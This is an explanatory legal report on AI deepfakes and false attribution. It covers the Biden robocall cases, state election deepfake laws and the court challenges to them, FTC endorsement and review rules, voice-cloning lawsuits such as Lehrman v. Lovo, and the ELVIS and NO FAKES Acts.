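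In February 2024, less than three weeks after the Biden robocall, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers who use one therefore generally need prior consent from the person they call.

The ruling requires the call recipient's consent but does not require anyone to ask the person whose voice the caller has cloned. A campaign could in principle play a senator's cloned voice to supporters who had signed up for its calls and still comply with this particular rule.

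The FCC has not finished its other plan, a July 2024 proposal that television and radio stations ask political advertisers whether their ads contain AI-generated content and, if so, tell the audience. The proposal would not ban any ad, and it would not apply to social media, where many of the 2026 deepfakes appeared. Regulators may not be able to ask stations for much more than disclosure, because federal law forbids stations to censor candidates' own ads.

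### What happened to Steve Kramer

Kramer, who commissioned the Biden robocall, was acquitted at his criminal trial. He has refused to pay the federal fine against him or anything in the civil lawsuit.

In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Steven Kramer, who was behind a robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice, of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. His lawyers had argued that the primary was a straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it, and that the message never named Biden. Juries don't give reasons, so it isn't clear which argument worked, if either did. Both depended on unusual facts and might not help another defendant.

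FCC (2024) proposed the $6 million fine for "apparent spoofing violations", meaning the misuse of Kathy Sullivan's phone number, so the FCC could have imposed it even if Kramer had hired a human impressionist. The commission made the fine final in September 2024 and gave him 30 days to pay before it would refer the matter to the Justice Department, according to Nextgov's *Mastermind behind Biden AI robocalls fined $6M by FCC* (2024). Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, settled with the FCC separately for $1 million.

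The League of Women Voters, a voting-rights group, brought the civil case with three people who had received the call. Kramer never appeared in court. On 21 November 2025 a federal judge entered a default judgment against him, ordered him to pay the three voters $22,500 in total, and permanently barred him from making similar robocalls nationwide. The judgment found violations of the Voting Rights Act, the telephone act and two New Hampshire laws on political messages, the League said.

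All three voters realised that the voice was fake, and they all voted. In a report quoted by League of Women Voters (2025), a magistrate judge concluded that they were still victims of an unlawful attempt to intimidate or coerce them. This principle is useful in other cases because it means a court can punish a forgery without proof that it changed anyone's vote.

The League called the judgment "critical precedent", which is too strong. When a defendant doesn't turn up, the court generally takes the plaintiffs' facts as true, and nobody argues the other side. An earlier ruling probably has more weight because two phone companies contested it. The court refused to dismiss the case against them and found that the plaintiffs had standing, meaning a concrete enough injury to sue. Those companies settled in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025),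 agreed that May. The League of Women Voters reports that they promised a compliance plan to stop misleading robocalls.

Kramer told reporters he had ignored the lawsuit "because I was already acquitted on 22 counts" (Insurance Journal, December 2025). The phone companies' promises may therefore be the most practical result of nearly two years of litigation, since the companies have a business to protect and other forgers will need a phone company to carry their calls.

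### What the states require

State laws mostly take one of two approaches. The more common is to require a disclaimer. New Mexico and Mississippi do this, and Colorado and Washington also want a label in the file's metadata. Other states, including Texas and Maryland, prohibit realistic impersonations intended to deceive voters. (A third group of laws lets people sue over uses of their likeness in general, including but not limited to political ones.)

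The details vary more than these labels suggest, as a comparison of four laws shows.

| Law | When it applies | Intent or effect required | Who can act | Satire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2019 | 30 days before an election | Intent to deceive, and to injure a candidate or influence the result | Prosecutors | No written exemption |
| Minnesota, 2023 | 90 days before an election or party convention, and during absentee voting | Intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | Prosecutors, the person depicted, injured candidates | No written exemption |
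| California's AB 2839, 2024 (struck down) | 120 days before an election | Reasonably likely to harm a candidate | Anyone who received the content | Allowed with a prescribed label |
| Montana, 2025 | 60 days before an election | Meant to deceive voters | State regulator, and plaintiffs seeking damages | Regulator treated some as exempt |

A time limit makes a law easier to defend, because it restricts speech only when a fake is hardest to rebut. But it also lets campaigns know when they can use fakes without breaking that law. The length of Montana's period is disputed. KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026) counts its 60 days back from the election, while lawyers challenging the law count them back from the start of voting.

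In most states a candidate can sue the ad's sponsor, but in Maryland only the state can act, so a candidate has to persuade an official that the case is urgent. Penalties range from small fines to prison. Under Minnesota's law a state or local candidate who breaks the rules also forfeits the nomination or office.

Most states exempt satire and let broadcasters show deepfakes in genuine news reports, often with a warning if the material may be AI-made. The news exemption is necessary because a journalist can hardly explain the Talarico deepfake without showing it.

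### Why the counts differ

Published totals of these laws depend largely on what is counted. Wiley Rein's figure of more than 30 includes likeness laws, so a count of election statutes alone would be lower. Totals also depend on whether they include laws that courts have struck down, such as California's and Hawaii's.

Sources can classify the same statute differently. Wiley Rein lists Montana among the states with likeness laws. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes Montana's law as a disclaimer requirement for negative AI ads, and KTVQ describes it as a prohibition. The last two descriptions are compatible, because a ban on unlabelled deepfakes is also a requirement to label them. A total for "states that ban deepfakes" means little without a list and a definition.

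### The Talarico advertisement under two kinds of law

Texas makes it a crime to create a deepfake video and have it published within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The law defines a deepfake video as one that is made to deceive and appears to show a real person doing something they never did. The offense carries up to a year in jail and a fine of up to $4,000.

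The Republican committee's ad about Talarico fits part of this definition. It shows him reading those posts aloud and sighing over them, which he never did, and the committee surely wanted to influence the election. Intent to deceive would be harder to prove, because the committee could point to the ad's label and narration. A prosecutor could answer that the label was hard to see.

The Texas law did not cover the ad's release in March, because the restricted period before the November election began on 4 October. The committee would have risked prosecution only if it had published the ad again in that last month. The autumn attack ads are closer to what Texas legislators had in mind, though any that looked like an obvious joke would again not meet the requirement of intent to deceive.

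If the same ad had attacked a candidate in New Mexico, the committee would have faced a simpler requirement under a disclaimer law. Wiley Rein describes such laws as requiring "clear, discernible" labels. The ad's faint label would be difficult to defend under that standard, and viewers would not learn from the narrator's phrase "dramatic reading" that AI made the performance.

But the committee could have complied with a disclaimer law by printing the disclaimer in a larger font, and the ad's invented remarks would then have been legal under that law. The ad's date protected its makers under Texas's law.

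### The free-speech dispute

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects political speech more strongly than almost any other kind, and the Supreme Court held in 2012 that it also protects many deliberate lies. A law that restricts speech because of its content must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling reason for the law and use the least restrictive means available.

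States argue that a forgery differs from an ordinary campaign lie. A voter who hears a Republican accuse a Democrat of something can discount the claim because it comes from an opponent, but seems to have no such reason to doubt the Democrat's own apparent confession. The preamble to the Montana Legislature's *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications* focuses on the victim, comparing a deepfake to forcing a person to say or do something on video. California's lawyers added that their law did not cover opinions and applied only to content that looked like an authentic record.

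Opponents answer that such laws let officials and rival candidates decide which political jokes people may tell, just when voters most want to hear them. Even a complaint that fails can do damage, because the speaker has to hire a lawyer and the election may be over before anyone rules. Others who see this may decide that their own parody isn't worth the trouble.

Both arguments are good, but they are largely about different cases. The states are thinking of fakes like the Biden call, while their opponents are thinking of a labelled spoof of a vice-president. It is hard to write a law that bans the first without also banning the second.

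### Kohls v. Bonta

Christopher Kohls makes political parodies under the name Mr Reagan. In July 2024 he posted a mock campaign ad in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without the label. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, said such videos should be illegal. Newsom signed two bills that September, and Kohls's lawyers sued within minutes, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024).

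The first bill, AB 2839, prohibited distributing realistic fakes of candidates, elected officials and voting equipment that were likely to harm a candidate or damage confidence in the result. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked it within weeks and struck it down in August 2025. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), he accepted that California has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes but rejected the means the state chose.

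Mendez first objected that the law treated fakes differently depending on their message and who used them. It punished fakes that hurt a candidate but allowed flattering ones, so a fake video of a senator rescuing a child from a river would have been legal. It also let candidates and broadcasters use deceptive material with a disclaimer while banning other people from using it at all.

Mendez's second objection was that too many people could sue, which in his view allowed "almost anyone to act as a censorship czar". Defamation law lets the injured person sue, but AB 2839 let anyone who received a video sue, and even people who reposted one could owe damages.

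California replied that satirists could add a label. Mendez found that the required label would have filled the whole screen in many of these videos, and wrote that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke". He also held that the law was too vague, partly because the state could not say whether Kohls's video broke it. The law had a provision for satire, and a better one would not have fixed the other defects, so Wiley Rein's summary is too simple in attributing the defeat to a missing exemption for satire.

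The order is less convincing on fact-checking. California's expert said that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for official corrections. Mendez preferred the plaintiffs' evidence that crowd-written notes on X and the chatbot Grok already correct falsehoods on a large scale. But the experiments with the fictional official John Carter suggest that a correction may not undo the harm even if it reaches everyone. AB 2839 was still too broad for other reasons, but a state with a narrower law could use such findings to show that counter-speech is not enough.

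The second bill, AB 2655, would have made large platforms block or remove deceptive content about candidates. Mendez struck it down in August 2025 too, because it conflicted with Section 230, as MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* explains. That federal law protects online platforms from most liability for what their users post. California appealed in September 2025, and the companies and creators filed their answer in March 2026. The briefs concern AB 2655, so the appeal seems unlikely to reverse the ruling against AB 2839. A separate California law that requires political committees to disclose AI in their ads was not part of the case.

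### The same parody in Minnesota

Kohls also challenged Minnesota's law, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had shared Musk's unlabelled copy of the Harris video. Minnesota's law comes closest of all these laws to defining false attribution. It covers recordings realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe, it protects any individual rather than only candidates, and it applies only if that individual did not consent. It would cover a fake endorsement attributed to a local nurse. It also covers any attempt to influence the result, so it doesn't treat flattering fakes more leniently, as California's law did.

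In February 2026, the federal appeals court for the region rejected a request to block Minnesota's election deepfake law, without deciding whether the law is constitutional. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reproduces the main reasoning. The judges held that Kohls had no standing because a video labelled as parody cannot reasonably be taken as fact and so isn't a deepfake under the statute. Franson had standing because she had shared the video without a label, but the judges refused her request because she had waited 16 months to sue over a law she had voted for.

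California's court and the appeals court in Minnesota's case thus read the same video in opposite ways. In California, Mendez found that ordinary people had mistaken such parodies for the real thing, whether or not they were labelled. The appeals court's reading protects Kohls, but he disputes it, arguing that his own parody may be realistic enough to be a crime. His lawyers, Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026), say that the word "parody" appears only in the video's title, not in the video itself, and that the statute depends only on how realistic the video is. On 9 March, they asked the full appeals court to reconsider.

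The appeals court's approach has the practical advantage of putting the legal risk on whoever removes the label, which is usually when a joke begins to deceive people. Its weakness is that a parodist must trust every prosecutor to read the law the same way.

X has also failed so far to block Minnesota's law. A judge first paused most of its lawsuit to wait for Kohls's appeal. In December 2025 she denied X an early victory because the company had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*. FindLaw explains that users who spread deepfakes may face charges under the law, but that the judge thought X itself was unlikely to be charged. The law has survived so far because no one with a strong enough claim has asked a court to block it in time.

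### Hawaii and Montana

In January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's 2024 ban on "materially deceptive media" because it discriminated by content and speaker, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The satirical website The Babylon Bee, which had also sued California, brought the challenge.

In the Montana case, a political committee called Accountability in State Government sent voters flyers with AI-altered photographs of state legislators. The images showed some legislators holding pride flags and wearing pronoun badges, and another pumping ten-dollar bills from a petrol pump. The committee's lawyers say in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026) that the images symbolised bills the legislators had supported.

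Three candidates complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, who opened an investigation in April. The committee sued in May. On 20 August, the day before a court hearing, the commissioner said that the flyers were satire and that he would dismiss all three complaints, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026). He was probably right, but he took four months to decide, and by then the primary was over. This is the strongest practical evidence for the opponents' argument about complaints, because these burdened the committee even though the regulator eventually sided with it.

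Judge Susan Watters ruled anyway on 16 September. She found that the law probably failed strict scrutiny, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, but limited her order to the plaintiffs. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reported that the committee and its treasurer, the former legislator Dan Bartel, could run the AI ads they had planned for the general election. Everyone else in Montana still had to obey the law.

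### What narrower law might survive

Mendez suggested several alternatives to AB 2839. A state could punish false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation. It could ban provably false statements about the time, place or manner of voting. Or it could let only candidates sue, and only if unprotected false speech had harmed them.

A ban on lies about voting procedure would be the easiest to defend, because a court can check the date of an election without judging anyone's politics. It would cover the Biden robocall's false message about saving a vote for November. With slightly wider wording, it could also cover fake withdrawals, such as those in Buenos Aires and Ireland, because a court can check just as easily whether a candidate is still running.

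It would not apply to most of the American ads of 2026, which attributed opinions to opponents and did not misstate how to vote. Talarico could sue under a law for injured candidates, but he would have to separate the harm caused by the invented remarks from the harm caused by his real posts. The nurse could not sue because she isn't a candidate.

A better model might combine Minnesota's consent test with limits from Mendez's order. The law would apply only to fakes that an ordinary viewer would take as genuine, whether they helped or hurt a candidate. Only the person depicted could sue, and a court would have to rule within days. A short, readable notice that the person never said the words would be a complete defence, and obvious parody would need no notice. The law would then no longer favour flattering fakes, and far fewer people could sue.

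A law limited to election speech might still fail, however fair its other terms are, because it is content-based and so would face strict scrutiny. An impersonation law that applied to every subject would be less open to that objection. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research group that supported California in court, compared AB 2839 to laws against impersonating officials and misusing people's likenesses, but conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly".

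### Could federal action override the state laws?

Section 230, a federal law, has already overridden one state deepfake law, California's AB 2655. The same argument would threaten any state law that requires platforms to remove users' deepfakes, but it does not protect a campaign that makes a deepfake.

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 on state AI laws is broader and less certain in its effect. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and asked officials to draft a federal statute that would override them. The order listed subjects the draft should leave to the states, including child safety but not election deepfakes. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade a judge, and a general override needs an act of Congress.

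So far private plaintiffs have done more to weaken these laws than the federal government has. AI Challenge Watch, which also tracks the task force, lists the Montana suit as a private challenge. Parodists, a satirical website and technology companies brought the other suits. In June 2026 Wiley Rein was still telling political advertisers to check the law of every state where they planned to run an ad.

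### South Korea, Brazil and the European Union

South Korea bans realistic deepfakes in election campaigning for the last 90 days before a vote. Before that period, campaigners may use them with a label. Breaking the ban is punishable by up to seven years in prison. The rule took effect in January 2024, and the National Election Commission found 129 violations in the first 19 days, ahead of that April's parliamentary election. The threat of prison did not deter everyone, but a regulator that searches for fakes can act much sooner than a candidate who has to find a lawyer.

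The South Korean ban applies even with consent, so candidates may not use realistic avatars of themselves in the 90 days before an election. Under that rule, the AI version of Bobby Rush's voice that he approved would be treated like a forgery.

In February 2024, Brazil's electoral court prohibited synthetic audio or video that creates or alters a person's image or voice to harm or favour a candidate. The ban covers living, dead and fictitious people, and applies even if the person has authorised the use. A candidate who breaks it can lose the right to run or, if elected, lose office.

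Unlike the American laws, these rules treat flattering fakes the same as hostile ones, and they would cover posthumous endorsements such as the Karunanidhi videos in Tamil Nadu. But they also forbid a candidate with a degenerative illness from campaigning with a copy of her own voice, which seems a serious drawback of keeping the rules simple. An American court would almost certainly strike down a ban that broad.

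The European Union's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, leaves authenticity mostly to other laws. It requires political ads to carry a label that identifies them as such and names who paid, and fines can reach 6% of a company's annual turnover. It does not require the consent of the person shown, so a sponsor could comply with it while using a deepfake. Article 50 of the AI Act separately requires labels on deepfakes.

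The biggest effect of the EU's political advertising regulation so far is that Google and Meta have both stopped selling political ads in the EU, complaining that the rules were unworkable. That removes the cheapest way to put a paid fake in front of millions of European voters. But the fakes in Slovakia and Ireland spread through ordinary posts, and the regulation generally doesn't cover unpaid posts in which people express personal opinions.

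## What do advertising and likeness laws forbid?

Commercial advertising has weaker First Amendment protection than campaign speech, so American law can restrict false endorsements of products more strictly than false endorsements of candidates. A seller who invents an endorsement may face action from a regulator for deceiving buyers and a lawsuit from the person depicted for using their identity. Most of this law predates generative AI and applies to it as written.

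### The Endorsement Guides and the review rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) explain how it applies that ban to endorsements, meaning promotional messages that consumers are likely to take as the views of someone other than the advertiser. An endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinions, findings, beliefs or experience. An endorsement that the seller made up fails this requirement, however good the product is.

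Advertisers may reword an endorsement if they don't present it as an exact quotation, but they may not distort it. They may keep using a celebrity's or expert's endorsement only while they have good reason to believe that the person still holds the view. That rule didn't apply to the Republican committee that had a fake James Talarico read out posts from 2021, because the Guides cover products and companies, not candidates. The committee's faint label is much like one of the Guides' examples of an inadequate disclosure, which is in small white text on a light background in a post that appears for five seconds.

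The Guides are not binding, so the FTC still has to prove that an advertisement broke the underlying ban. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) is binding and took effect that October. It forbids a business to write, create or sell a testimonial that materially misrepresents whether the person exists, whether they used or otherwise experienced the product, or what their experience was. A business also may not spread such a testimonial about its own products if it knew or should have known that the testimonial was false.

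Courts can impose civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025). If a court counted each of 250 fake ads as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $13.3 million.

The rule does not list consent among the things a testimonial must not misrepresent. Suppose a nurse really takes a sleep medicine and sleeps better. A cloned video of her describing this might misrepresent none of the three listed things, even though she never agreed to appear. FTC staff guidance partly fills this gap by treating an unauthorised celebrity avatar that praises a product as a violation if reasonable consumers would think the celebrity really gave the testimonial. The same provisions protect people who are not famous. But the guidance is not definitive, and a defendant could argue that the rule's text requires a false claim about experience. The FTC could then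 still rely on the general ban and the honest-opinion principle, but the rule's penalties would not be available.

Advertising agencies, public relations firms and brokers can be liable for creating or selling fake testimonials, as can influencers who lie about having used a product. Ordinary consumers cannot be liable for what they write, and a website that only hosts customers' reviews is exempt. A company that relies on affiliates, as the supplement seller Wellness Nest does, would probably dispute what it "should have known". Under the staff guidance, businesses should act on red flags, and a public blog teaching affiliates to deepfake doctors would be a major red flag if the company had seen it.

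The person depicted cannot sue under the rule. They can only report the ad and hope that the FTC takes an interest.

### What the FTC has enforced

National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) reports that the only significant enforcement activity in the rule's first year or so was a set of warning letters to ten unnamed companies in December 2025. In April 2026 the FTC brought a case against TruHeight, which sold supplements it claimed made children taller. The FTC alleged that employees and vendors had written reviews and that bots ran social media profiles posing as customers. The final order imposed a $4 million judgment. The company and its two principals can't afford the full amount, so the FTC will suspend the rest once they have paid $750,000.

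In May the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, alleging that it advertised nonexistent local repair firms and posted five-star reviews for them. The complaint seeks civil penalties under the Consumer Reviews Rule, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*.

No public case under the rule seems to involve an AI clone of a real endorser. The rule plainly forbids a fake doctor from describing patients he never had, so the main obstacle to enforcement is probably finding the sellers. The government could find and name TruHeight and Premium Home Service, but many sellers behind celebrity deepfakes use disposable accounts, often from abroad.

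The FTC has also retreated from pursuing companies that make the tools. In September 2024 it accused Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, of giving subscribers the means to deceive. The FTC alleged that Rytr's review generator added specific details that users had never supplied, so the reviews they published would almost certainly be false. Rytr settled, and that December the commission voted 3–2 for an order banning it from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials.

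The FTC set that order aside entirely on 22 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). The warning letter about fake reviews is dated the same day.

Under the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, a supplier can be liable for a customer's deception if it wrote the deceptive material itself, if its product is inherently deceptive, or if it knows or has reason to know that the customer will use the product to deceive. The commission found that the complaint against Rytr met none of these conditions. Some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false one. The order quotes the chairman's earlier argument that the complaint's theory would also condemn makers of pencils, paper and printers.

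The lack of evidence of publication seriously weakened the case. The comparison with pencils is less convincing, because a pencil doesn't make up details such as how long a battery lasted. The decision also leaves toolmakers open to liability if they know what a customer is doing. A voice-cloning company that kept serving an advertiser after a doctor complained about his cloned voice would be in a much worse legal position than Rytr.

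### False endorsement under the Lanham Act

People depicted in a fake ad have to bring their own claims. The Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, lets them sue over commercial use of their identity if it is likely to confuse consumers about whether they sponsor or approve of a product. Besides likely confusion, they must show that their identity works like a trademark, meaning that buyers use it to tell who backs a product. They do not have to prove that the advertiser meant to deceive. Woody Allen sued a company under this law in the 1980s for advertising with a lookalike.

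*Lehrman v. Lovo* tested how far the Lanham Act protects a cloned voice. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, voice actors in New York, sold recordings on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, for $1,200 and $400 respectively. They allege that the buyers were working for Lovo, which sells AI voices, and had promised to use Lehrman's recordings only for academic research and Sage's only for internal test scripts. The actors later heard a podcast narrated by what sounded like Lehrman's voice. Lovo had been selling clones of both voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

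Judge J. Paul Oetken (2025), in *Opinion and Order*, dismissed Lehrman and Sage's Lanham Act claims that July. He accepted that a voice can identify a person as well as a face can, and that a plaintiff does not have to be a celebrity. But customers paid Lehrman and Sage for the sound of their narration, so their voices were mainly the product and not a sign of its source. He worried that a broader rule would let an actor sue a newcomer who sounded similar.

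A fake endorsement that names the person is closer to the Woody Allen case than to this one, because the advertiser is using that person's reputation. But Oetken repeated an earlier court's view that a completely anonymous face cannot support a claim, because consumers would not infer that an unknown person was endorsing anything. The Lanham Act is therefore most useful to celebrities, and perhaps to professionals whom buyers in their field would recognise.

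### The right of publicity

Lehrman and Sage had more success with the right of publicity, a person's legal right to control commercial use of their name, voice or appearance. State law governs this right, and the details vary by state. In New York, a plaintiff must prove that someone used their name, picture or voice within the state for advertising or trade without written consent. The plaintiff must be recognisable but does not have to be famous.

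Lovo argued that the New York statute did not protect living people from digital replicas, because legislators had mentioned replicas only in a later provision about the dead. Oetken disagreed because New York's highest court had already held that a computer-generated image could count as a living person's portrait, and he saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly. He also rejected the idea that Lovo could avoid liability by giving the clones fictitious names. He allowed claims for breach of contract and under the state's consumer protection law to proceed as well.

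Oetken ruled only that the case could continue, which meant assuming that the actors' account was true. The actors may never get a judgment, because Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, which normally means liquidation, and Oetken paused the case in May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the company listed assets of about $245,000. That amount would cover little of a class-action award.

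Plaintiffs in New York must also sue within one year of first publication, and Oetken found no rule that would delay the start of that period until they discovered the misuse. This is harsh on private individuals, who may learn of a fake only when a colleague happens to see it. Oetken did accept that new clips might restart the period, because a voice clone keeps producing new material, unlike an old photograph that is merely recirculated.

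In a second voice case, under way in California, former NPR host David Greene alleges that Google copied his voice for the default male host of NotebookLM, a product that turns a user's documents into a podcast. Google argued that federal copyright law overrode his state claims. Loeb & Loeb's *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026) explains that a federal court disagreed and sent the case back to state court, because copyright can protect a recording but not a voice.

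The court relied on *Midler v. Ford*, a 1988 decision about a car commercial in which a singer imitated Bette Midler. It held that the reasoning in *Midler* applies equally to an AI imitator, but did not decide whether Google had imitated Greene.

*Midler* protects distinctive voices that are widely known, so it offers little to a private person. California also has a statute that covers anyone. It provides damages of at least $750, and the loser must pay the winner's legal fees. A film star can claim the large fee an advertiser would have paid for a real endorsement. A nurse has the same right, but her endorsement has no established market price, and she would have to pay the other side's legal fees if she lost.

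### Defamation

Defamation law protects reputation, whether or not the false statement appears in an advertisement. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant made a false statement of fact about them to others, that it was damaging, and that the defendant was at fault. For a private person, proving carelessness is usually enough. A public figure must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This is normally hard to prove, but someone who deliberately fabricates a speech knows that the person never gave it.

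Proving harm to reputation is often the bigger problem in a libel claim, because praising a product or backing a policy is not usually shameful. The US Supreme Court considered a similar case in 1909. A Chicago newspaper had printed an ad in which a nurse recommended a brand of whiskey for her patients. The portrait beside it showed a woman named Peck, who was not a nurse and did not drink. The court let Peck's claim go to a jury. It reasoned that an ad can be libellous if it would lower someone in the eyes of "an important and respectable part of the community", even if most people would think nothing of it.

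In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the same court held that an altered quotation can be defamatory if the change materially affects its meaning. It also recognised that a fabricated quotation can injure someone by making them appear to hold an attitude they don't. Talarico could use this reasoning against the admiring remarks that the Republican committee invented, but not against the posts he really wrote. The committee would answer that viewers would take the remarks as mockery.

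### The ELVIS Act and the NO FAKES Act

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, extended the state's protection of names and likenesses to voices, including simulated ones. It covers everyone, famous or not. One provision concerns advertising and fundraising, but another makes it unlawful to publish a person's voice or likeness knowing that they did not authorise the use, even if nothing is for sale.

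The ELVIS Act also applies to makers of tools whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's likeness or voice without permission. It would probably cover a website that offered only a clone of Taylor Swift's voice, but not a general voice-cloning service. Record companies can sue on behalf of artists under exclusive contract, which gives those musicians a well-funded ally that most people lack.

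The act exempts uses that the First Amendment protects, such as news reporting, criticism and parody. Critics say that with such broad wording, film-makers and impersonators will have to go to court to find out whether the exemption covers them. The act's supporters in the music industry wanted a law that covered cloned singing as well as false advertising.

The NO FAKES Act, a bill before Congress, would create a similar right nationwide. It would let people act against realistic, unauthorised replicas of their voice or appearance, even when the replica is not used to sell anything, and would require platforms to remove copies after a valid complaint. Its sponsors introduced the latest text in May 2026, and the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

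Supporters include SAG-AFTRA, record companies and OpenAI. They argue that a victim's protection should not depend on which state they live in, and that quick removal helps victims more than damages years later. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposed the 2025 version, argued that platforms facing heavy damages would take down lawful parody to be safe and install filters that cannot detect it.

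Both sides have a point, and the choice depends partly on how often people would misuse the complaints system. Requiring platforms to restore a disputed video quickly, unless the person depicted went to court, would reduce the risk to satire but would also let a determined forger keep a fake online longer.

Someone else may also end up owning the right to a person's likeness. Oetken described two trademark disputes in which people lost control of a family name or their own. Jacques Cousteau's granddaughter could not use his name and likeness in her business because he had assigned the rights to a society. In the other dispute, a court ordered an influencer to hand over social media accounts to a company that had bought rights to her name, though an appeals court later set aside part of that order. A likeness law that allows broad licences could similarly let a studio or record company control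 a replica that its subject no longer wants. The bill's requirement that licences describe the intended uses helps guard against this.

### New York's law on invented performers

Unlike these laws, a New York law that took effect in June 2026 deals with invented people, so it doesn't concern consent. It requires advertisers to disclose conspicuously when an ad contains a "synthetic performer", so that viewers don't mistake an invented person for a human actor. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones.

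An advertiser must therefore label a nurse it invents, and it needs written permission under the older Civil Rights Law to copy a real one. If the invented nurse says that a medicine cured her insomnia, the ad may break the FTC's rule even if it labels her, by implying that a customer exists who doesn't.

### India and Denmark

Indian courts have moved faster than American ones, even though India has no dedicated statute. In September 2023 the Delhi High Court granted the actor Anil Kapoor an interim order barring named sellers and unknown persons from using his name, image, voice and catchphrase for commercial gain, including through AI. Other celebrities have since won similar orders.

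A court order against unknown persons is useful when sellers use disposable accounts to hide who they are, because platforms can act on it before anyone identifies the sellers. But a judge who grants one early in a case may hear only the celebrity's side, and few private citizens can afford to apply for one.

In 2025, Denmark's government proposed amending copyright law to let anyone object when others share realistic digital imitations of their face, voice or body without consent, with an exception for parody and satire. As in the NO FAKES bill, protection would not depend on fame or on a sale. The proposal therefore suits cases of false attribution better than most American publicity laws do, although a person would still have to find the fake and ask for its removal.

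### One nurse, two videos

Suppose an anonymous seller makes an AI clone of a nurse at a local hospital. In the seller's video, the clone recommends a non-prescription sleep medicine and says it has helped her patients. A month later, a campaign committee uses the same clone in a video to say that she supports a ballot measure on hospital funding. The nurse did not agree to either video, and neither has a label.

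| Law | Medicine video | Ballot video |
|---|---|---|
| FTC rule and general ban | Forbidden, but only the government can enforce them | Do not apply, because nothing is for sale |
| Lanham Act | Weak unless buyers would recognise her | Weaker, because the use is political |
| New York likeness law | Strong | Weak, because it excludes matters of public interest |
| California likeness statute | Strong | Probably exempt |
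| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Strong | Possible, but open to a First Amendment defence |
| Defamation | Plausible if it harms her professional standing | Difficult |
| NO FAKES bill, if passed | Would apply | Would probably apply |

The medicine video is unlawful in several ways. The invented patients alone would break the FTC's rule, and the video plainly uses the nurse's name and face for advertising. She could also argue, much as Peck did, that colleagues would think less of a nurse who promoted an unproven remedy.

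Most of these claims do not apply to the ballot video, even though the forgery is identical. California's likeness statute does not require consent for uses in connection with "any political campaign." Legislators presumably wanted to let campaigns show an opponent's photograph without asking, but the statute makes no exception for a fabricated speech. In New York, she would have to show that the committee used her likeness for advertising or trade, and the committee would reply that hospital funding is a matter of public interest. A defamation claim would help only if appearing to support the measure would seriously damage her reputation, perhaps because it would cut her own colleagues' jobs. An election deepfake law like Minnesota's would help her more, but few states have one that protects people who are not candidates.

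A famous person would have more legal options. In 2008 the singer Jackson Browne sued John McCain's presidential campaign and the Republican Party over an ad that used his song "Running on Empty". The judge held that the ad's being political was not enough reason to dismiss his false endorsement claim, and the defendants settled and apologised. Browne could show that voters knew his voice and might think he backed McCain. The nurse would struggle to prove that her identity works like a trademark, though she may be just as persuasive to her neighbours.

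She has good claims against the medicine seller, but she may collect nothing because the seller may be untraceable. The committee would be easy to find, since it probably has to register and name a treasurer, but she would have little to sue it for. She could try suing the platform, but it would use Section 230 as a defense, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether that law's exception for intellectual property covers state publicity claims. One court let Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia news presenter, sue Facebook over a dating ad that used her photograph. Federal courts in California would probably have dismissed the same claim.
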